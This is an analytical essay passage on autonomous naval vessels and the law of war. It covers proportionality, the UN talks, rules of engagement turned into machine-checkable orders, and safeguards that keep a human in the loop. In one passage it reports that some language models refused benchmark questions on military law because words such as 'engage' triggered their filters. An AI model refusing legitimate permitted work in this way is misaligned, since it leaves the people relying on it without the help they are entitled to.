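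The law of mines was an early attempt at machine limits, but it also contains duties that no device can perform alone. Whoever lays mines must record their positions, warn shipping as soon as military conditions allow and clear the mines after the fighting. In 2026, Just Security wrote that Iran had reportedly lost track of its mines near the Strait of Hormuz, which is a breach in itself. A state also may not mine an enemy's coast for the sole purpose of intercepting commercial shipping, and people must apply that rule because no timer can test for purpose.

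### Weighing harm to civilians

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. At sea the assessment is often short because targeting is "platform-based", so harm to the crew of a lawful target, including any civilians, is not counted. The assessment covers only the risk to other ships and people within reach of the weapon's effects. Far out at sea there may be no such risk, and Just Security found no question of proportionality in the sinking of the Dena.

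A programmer can implement part of the proportionality rule as a distance check. If the vessel has good evidence that no civilian ship or structure is within a generous distance of the target, the expected civilian harm is close to zero and the vessel doesn't need to weigh it against the military advantage. The vessel can check this condition, provided that its sensors can detect small wooden boats as well as tankers. If a civilian ship or structure may be within that distance, the vessel refers the decision to a commander.

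Suppose a ferry with 200 people aboard is near an enemy corvette, and a program estimates a 2% chance that attacking the corvette would sink the ferry and kill everyone aboard. The expected loss is 0.02 × 200 = 4 lives. This figure may help the commander, but the law doesn't specify how many lives may be lost to destroy a corvette. The value of the attack also depends on the wider operation, such as whether the corvette is about to fire on a troop convoy or is on its way to be scrapped. An engineer who set a limit of five lives per corvette would be making a moral and legal decision about how many deaths to accept in every future attack.

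### How much to leave to the machine

The case for allowing some autonomy is stronger at sea than on land. Nasu and Letts point out that naval warfare mainly targets objects and platforms, not individuals. A warship is large, belongs to a known class and remains a lawful target all day, whereas a person on land may be a fighter, a civilian or a fighter who is surrendering. As precedent, supporters can also cite a mine the U.S. Navy once deployed, which launched a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine's sound.

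That argument works best for enemy warships in waters with little civilian traffic. Nasu and Letts themselves conclude that setting an autonomous weapon to watch a shipping lane used by civilians and enemy warships would be unlawful if the weapon could not direct its attacks at military objectives alone.

Others want a person to make every evaluative judgement. The San Remo Manual addresses its precautions to "those who plan, decide upon or execute an attack", and it measures military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A commander who approves a target list on Monday cannot know what the circumstances will be on Thursday. A supporter of autonomy could answer that sinking a warship will still be an advantage on Thursday. This is persuasive for warships, but much less so for the grain ship, whose status may change within the hour. How long a commander's decision remains valid should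 therefore probably depend on the class of target.

The Pentagon's January 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, but designers may still require it. Schmitt and Goddard reported in 2017 that, under the plans at the time, the Sea Hunter could launch a torpedo only on a human command.

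The ICRC would go further. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation, for example to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians. A vessel that could attack only enemy warships in waters without civilians might fit within those limits, but one that used a learning program to decide which merchant ships were helping the enemy would not. The proposed ban on targeting people could also affect attacks on small boats, because using a program trained to recognise the men in a boat is close to targeting the men themselves.

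### The UN talks

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. By 2019 its expert group had agreed that existing law, including the rules on precautions and proportionality, applies to these weapons. Since then, states have disputed whether that law is enough.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians badly exposed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major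 military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the subject.

On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". A navy that deploys an armed autonomous vessel before 2029 will therefore probably do so under existing law and its own policy.

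The effect on ships will depend largely on how the group defines autonomous weapons. UN guidance describes them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A mine set to detonate at the sound of one kind of ship seems to fit that description. States that rely on such mines are unlikely to accept a ban that covers them, and any one of these states could block a consensus. The drafters may have to exempt mines or write separate rules for attacks on warships.

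## Turning rules of engagement into machine-checked orders

A navy's rules of engagement already look more like a program than any other rules its uncrewed vessels must follow. Staff officers choose them from numbered lists, fill in the blanks and send changes in standard messages. But deciding whether to fire in self-defence often requires judging hostile intent, which no list defines completely.

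### A menu of numbered permissions

Most real rules of engagement are secret, so the best public guide to their structure is a training text. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is one that any nation can use. Its publisher, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, does not appear to have issued a later edition. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a more recent guide with the same purpose.

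The Sanremo text is a menu. Each numbered series covers one activity, and the letters within it offer alternatives. Series 22, for example, deals with unauthorised boarding of ships and aircraft:

- 22A prohibits the use of force to prevent it.
- 22B permits non-deadly force to protect the ships that the drafter names.
- 22C permits force up to and including deadly force to protect them.

The drafters choose a letter and replace each "SPECIFY" with a ship, an area or a distance. Every set of rules must include a choice on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, protecting others, warnings and carrying weapons. In an armed conflict, it must also cover targets and neutrals. Commanders must assume they have no authority for anything the rules leave out, except self-defence and ordinary rights of navigation.

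A senior commander can also retain a rule, which leaves it dormant until that commander activates it, perhaps for one encounter, one area or a few hours. For example, a patrol's orders might include disabling fire, which aims to stop a ship without sinking it, but reserve it to the force commander. Three types of message handle changes during a mission: one to request a rule, one to authorise it and one to put it into effect. Subordinate commanders may tighten the rules but not loosen them. Some states also have standing rules that apply between missions. The American military's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) covers the US set and advises that lawyers and operators "must speak the same language". For an autonomous vessel, programmers also need to understand the terms that lawyers and operators use.

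With the list and the message log, an examiner could establish which permissions were in force at any minute of a patrol and who had granted them. In that respect, rules of engagement are a better specification than the collision regulations. But software also needs instructions for when to use a permission. Rule 22C allows deadly force against boarders without specifying when to use it, and Cole and colleagues leave that to the commander's judgement. A commander who finds a rule unclear must also ask for clarification at once, whereas software would first have to recognise that the rule was unclear.

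### From the ethical governor to checked missions

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. It sat between a robot's planning software and its weapon, and checked each proposed attack against constraints taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It allowed an attack only if no constraint forbade it and at least one required it. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked an attack because the rules prohibited attacks there.

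The governor was reliable only if the facts it received were accurate. If the drone's sensors had labelled mourners in an open field as fighters, the attack could have passed every check. Lucas (2013), a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, thought it unnecessary to give machines anything like human moral reasoning. He argued that navies need machines that work reliably and safely and conform to international law. Even this more modest goal requires the machine to have correct labels for the people it detects.

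Researchers at the same school had been building underwater vehicles since the early 1990s. The first, Phoenix, planned with a rich form of logic, and they concluded that nobody could in general prove such a program correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, used a simpler design in which every outcome of a phase led to a named next phase, so they could check all the possible outcomes. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, extended this design to missions that may involve force:

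1. Planners divide the mission into phases, each with a goal. They add constraints, such as the no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions listed by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints*.
2. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, and each result leads to a named next phase. An exception includes an actual or imminent breach of a constraint.
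3. Software translates the orders into short logical statements. Planners can then search them for contradictions and missing steps, such as an attack phase with no human permission before it.
4. The planners run the mission in simulation, correct it and repeat the checks before the vessel sails.

A mission of eight phases, each with three possible results, has at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of results if no phase repeats. A computer can check them all in moments. If phases can repeat, as they do in a search, the planners must add a stopping condition, such as a time limit or a minimum fuel level.

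Brutzman and colleagues wrote four test missions of increasing difficulty.

| Mission | The uncrewed vessel's task | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find the sailor and stay close until rescue | Must not get in the way of the human rescuers |
| Lifeboat | Find and track a lifeboat beyond the horizon | Distance, lost communications and low fuel |
| Pirate boats | Warn boats that are seizing a merchant ship, and attack them if ordered | Gradual escalation to deadly force |
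| Hospital ship | Respond to a warship's radar signals coming from a hospital ship | Deliberate deception by an enemy |

In the hospital ship mission, the researchers compared two software designs. The design that reacted to the signals alone attacked the hospital ship, while the one that first had to classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and then obtain human permission, did not. The comparison illustrates the value of the extra steps but hardly tests them, because the researchers drew both decision charts themselves.

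By 2020, they had run the eight-phase sailor mission in an interactive simulation, using two programming languages. They concluded that the four missions showed the method to be logically sound, but still listed full demonstrations of all four, with logical validation, as future work. Their checks can establish that a vessel's orders never allow it to fire without permission, but sensor trials are needed to establish whether it can tell a pirate from a fisherman. They proposed that vessels qualify for one level of mission at a time, much as sailors do.

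### Language models as drafters and judges

Translating rules by hand is slow, but language models can now draft the translations in seconds. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends checking every draft before a person adopts it. The check covers the draft's syntax, its vocabulary and its results on stored cases, and reports which decisions the new rule would change. Where no complete check exists, the draft can only be used to start a review. For rules of engagement, a program could confirm that a drafted rule still lets only the force commander authorise disabling fire, but not that it captures what the commander means by hostile intent.

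*TellOnce* (2026), a paper on software that writes code, sorts rules by how far a machine can check them. Ordinary code checks the simplest rules, a language model checks those that need interpretation, and some clear rules serve only as guidance. Ambiguous rules stay inactive. A navy could not safely treat every ambiguous rule this way. Leaving out an ambiguous permission makes a vessel more cautious, but leaving out an ambiguous exception, such as "except near fishing vessels", would widen the permission it was meant to limit. An unclear exception should therefore suspend the whole permission until a person clarifies it.

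*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model checks plans against written rules of engagement during a mission. In a simulated land checkpoint, the software retrieves the three rules that seem most relevant to each command. A language model makes a plan, and the same model, with different instructions, judges it. If someone's intent is ambiguous, the system keeps monitoring by default. The best of four small models succeeded on all ten test commands and took 4.17 seconds on average.

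Ten successes prove little, because a system that failed 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.049). A model that misreads a rule when planning may also misread it when judging, and neither step uses a rule that ranked fourth in the search, even if that rule is crucial.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. Scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. None of the models was among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones would probably do better. But the answers came directly from the source texts, so the questions test knowledge of the rules more than the ability to judge a boat's intentions. A few models refused some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" or "hostile intent" triggered their safety filters. Such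 refusals would matter if a vessel's orders depended on the model's approval.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes running rules of engagement as executable clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. For some classes of engagement, several officers would each have to approve through separate systems, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. This requirement is close to a machine version of a retained rule. An unauthorised learning update could cancel the vessel's registration. The proposal leaves its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

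### A boat that does not answer

The patrol vessel is on the high seas in peacetime. Its rules allow warnings, and they allow deadly force in its own defence only if an officer ashore finds hostile intent. At 14:00, it detects an unidentified boat 3 nautical miles away, closing at 30 knots. At that rate, the boat will arrive in six minutes. A planner might write these phases, with distances chosen for illustration:

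1. **14:00, 3 miles.** The vessel hails the boat by radio. If the boat identifies itself satisfactorily or turns away, the phase succeeds and the patrol resumes. Two minutes of silence count as failure and start the next phase.
2. **14:02, 2 miles.** The vessel broadcasts a warning, changes course and records whether the boat follows.
3. **14:04, 1 mile.** The boat has followed. The vessel sends its track and camera images to the officer and asks for a decision.
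4. **14:05, half a mile.** The officer decides whether the boat shows hostile intent, with about a minute left.

The times assume that the closing speed does not change. Turning directly away at 12 knots would gain a few minutes.

| Condition | Measurable or a judgement? |
|---|---|
| The boat is within 1 mile and closing at 30 knots | Measurable |
| It has not answered the hail or the warning | Measurable, though its radio may be off or broken |
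| It followed the vessel's change of course | Measurable |
| It can do serious harm | Partly measurable, if a camera can detect a weapon |
| It is about to attack | Judgement |
| Nothing short of force would be enough | Judgement |
| The response is no greater than required | Judgement, though software can limit the choice of weapon |

Cole and colleagues require both capability and intention for a finding of hostile intent. They list indicators such as aiming weapons, closing within weapon range, tracking a ship with targeting radar and ignoring warnings, but add that there is "no checklist" that settles the question. A fishing crew chasing the vessel away from their nets, with the radio off, could meet every measurable condition in the table without intending any harm. An attacker can also look harmless. In 2000, attackers in Yemen used a disguised boat full of explosives to bomb the American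 destroyer USS Cole. Brutzman and colleagues say the ship's rules of engagement had hindered its response.

The specification can make the measurable conditions necessary but not sufficient for firing. An examiner could then verify that the vessel sent each warning and waited long enough, and that the officer had the evidence before deciding. People could still review the officer's finding itself.

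If the link fails at 14:04, before the officer can answer, the result depends on a default that somebody chose before the vessel sailed.

| Default when the link fails | If the boat is attacking | If the boat is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a human and hold fire | The vessel may be lost, with nobody aboard | Nobody is hurt |
| Treat silence as permission after 60 seconds | The vessel may save itself | The vessel may kill the boat's crew |

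Brutzman and colleagues list "time-outs for delegation" among the ways to encode a rule of engagement, so their mission language could express either default: treating silence as permission to fire, or waiting. The logical checks might pass both, because neither contradicts itself. If one such boat in 50 were attacking, treating silence as permission would on average mean firing on 49 harmless boats to protect one uncrewed vessel, so waiting is clearly the better default in this case.

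If the vessel waits, an enemy who jams the link can approach without being shot at. In its fallback state, the vessel should therefore turn away, sound its horn and keep recording. The choice is harder if the vessel is guarding a crewed ship. An officer could authorise force in advance for an hour and a small area, but would be judging a boat that nobody had yet seen. The Lieber Institute explains that American policy requires the people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to comply with the applicable rules of engagement, so the officer would still be responsible for that choice.

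### Whether an empty vessel may defend itself

The example assumes that the vessel may defend itself. Individual self-defence protects people, and nobody is aboard. Unit self-defence lets a commander protect the unit, but it is debatable whether an uncrewed vessel is a unit or merely a unit's property.

Whether the vessel counts as a unit or as property determines which series in the Sanremo menu applies. If it is a unit, series 11 can permit deadly force against an imminent attack. If it is property, series 40 offers a choice of no force, non-deadly force or deadly force, though some states' laws restrict deadly force in defence of property. Series 11 also has a rule for property whose loss would put lives in the unit at imminent risk. That rule might cover an uncrewed vessel whose radar gives a crewed ship its only warning of an incoming missile, but not one patrolling alone.

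Those who favour a right of self-defence can point to Iran's seizure of two American surface vessels in 2022. If uncrewed vessels never resist, an adversary risks little by seizing them. The case against deadly force is that a government can replace a vessel but not the people in the boat. A navy could reasonably allow non-deadly force against boarders under rule 22B, and reserve deadly force for attacks that also endanger people. Whatever it decides, it can use the menu's spare numbers to write a rule that names uncrewed vessels. That would settle what the software may do, though a court could still find the rule unlawful.

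### Allies and secrets

Allies may differ on self-defence and hostile intent. Some states consider unit self-defence a duty as well as a right, and some let higher authorities limit it. Some treat hostile intent as a matter of mission accomplishment rather than self-defence. The American rules are also open to dispute. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn calls for recalibrating their provisions on force.

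These differences matter when vessels sail together. Suppose a fast boat is closing on one ally's frigate, and another ally's uncrewed vessel is better placed to stop it. The uncrewed vessel may fire only if its rules extend unit self-defence to the frigate. If they don't, it will hold fire, even though the frigate's captain may be counting on its help. Cole and colleagues do not expect allies to agree on every measure, but they consider it critical that each state share its rules with the force commander. They provide a table for comparing those rules, which software could search for gaps before the force sails.

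Some outside examination is possible even when the rules are secret. Cole and colleagues explain that states generally classify rules for actual operations at the same level as the operation plan, whereas rules for training are often unclassified. An outside examiner could therefore test the software with training rules, and a cleared examiner could repeat the tests with the real ones. The method itself need not be secret, since the Naval Postgraduate School has a public repository for the project, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*.

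But outsiders still could not judge whether the real rules were lawful. The navy could give an independent inspector a sealed, digitally signed copy before each patrol. After an incident, the inspector could confirm which rules the vessel had carried, even if the public never read them.

### Predictable and outdated orders

Critics can object that an enemy will learn coded rules by testing them. If the vessel always requests a decision at 1 mile, a boat could repeatedly approach to 1.1 miles, record the response and leave. Crewed ships also follow drills, but their officers can notice the pattern and change their response.

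Some predictability is useful, because a warning works only if the other crew understands what will follow. The Sanremo text includes formats for announcing warning zones to shipping. A navy can make hails and warnings predictable while keeping the conditions for force secret. It can also vary the distance at which the vessel requests help, if the vessel logs each setting. The officer's judgement is the least predictable part, which is another reason to keep a person in the decision.

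Rules can also become outdated. A ceasefire may begin while the vessel is out of contact, or an enemy may start using fishing boats. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026), which applies its method to self-driving cars, notes that even a small change can force revisions across many connected rules. Its software checks each new rule for syntax, consistency and safety before adding it. A navy could run the same checks and replay stored encounters to see which decisions had changed.

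None of this helps a vessel that never receives the update. Brutzman and colleagues propose signed messages and a shared ledger that reveals gaps, so the vessel could discover after reconnecting that it had missed an order. While it is disconnected, its permissions to use force should expire after a set time, but its prohibitions should remain. A vessel that missed news of the ceasefire would stop attacking when its permission ran out, though it might still fire in the hours before that. Shorter permissions reduce this risk but require the vessel to break radio silence more often to renew them.
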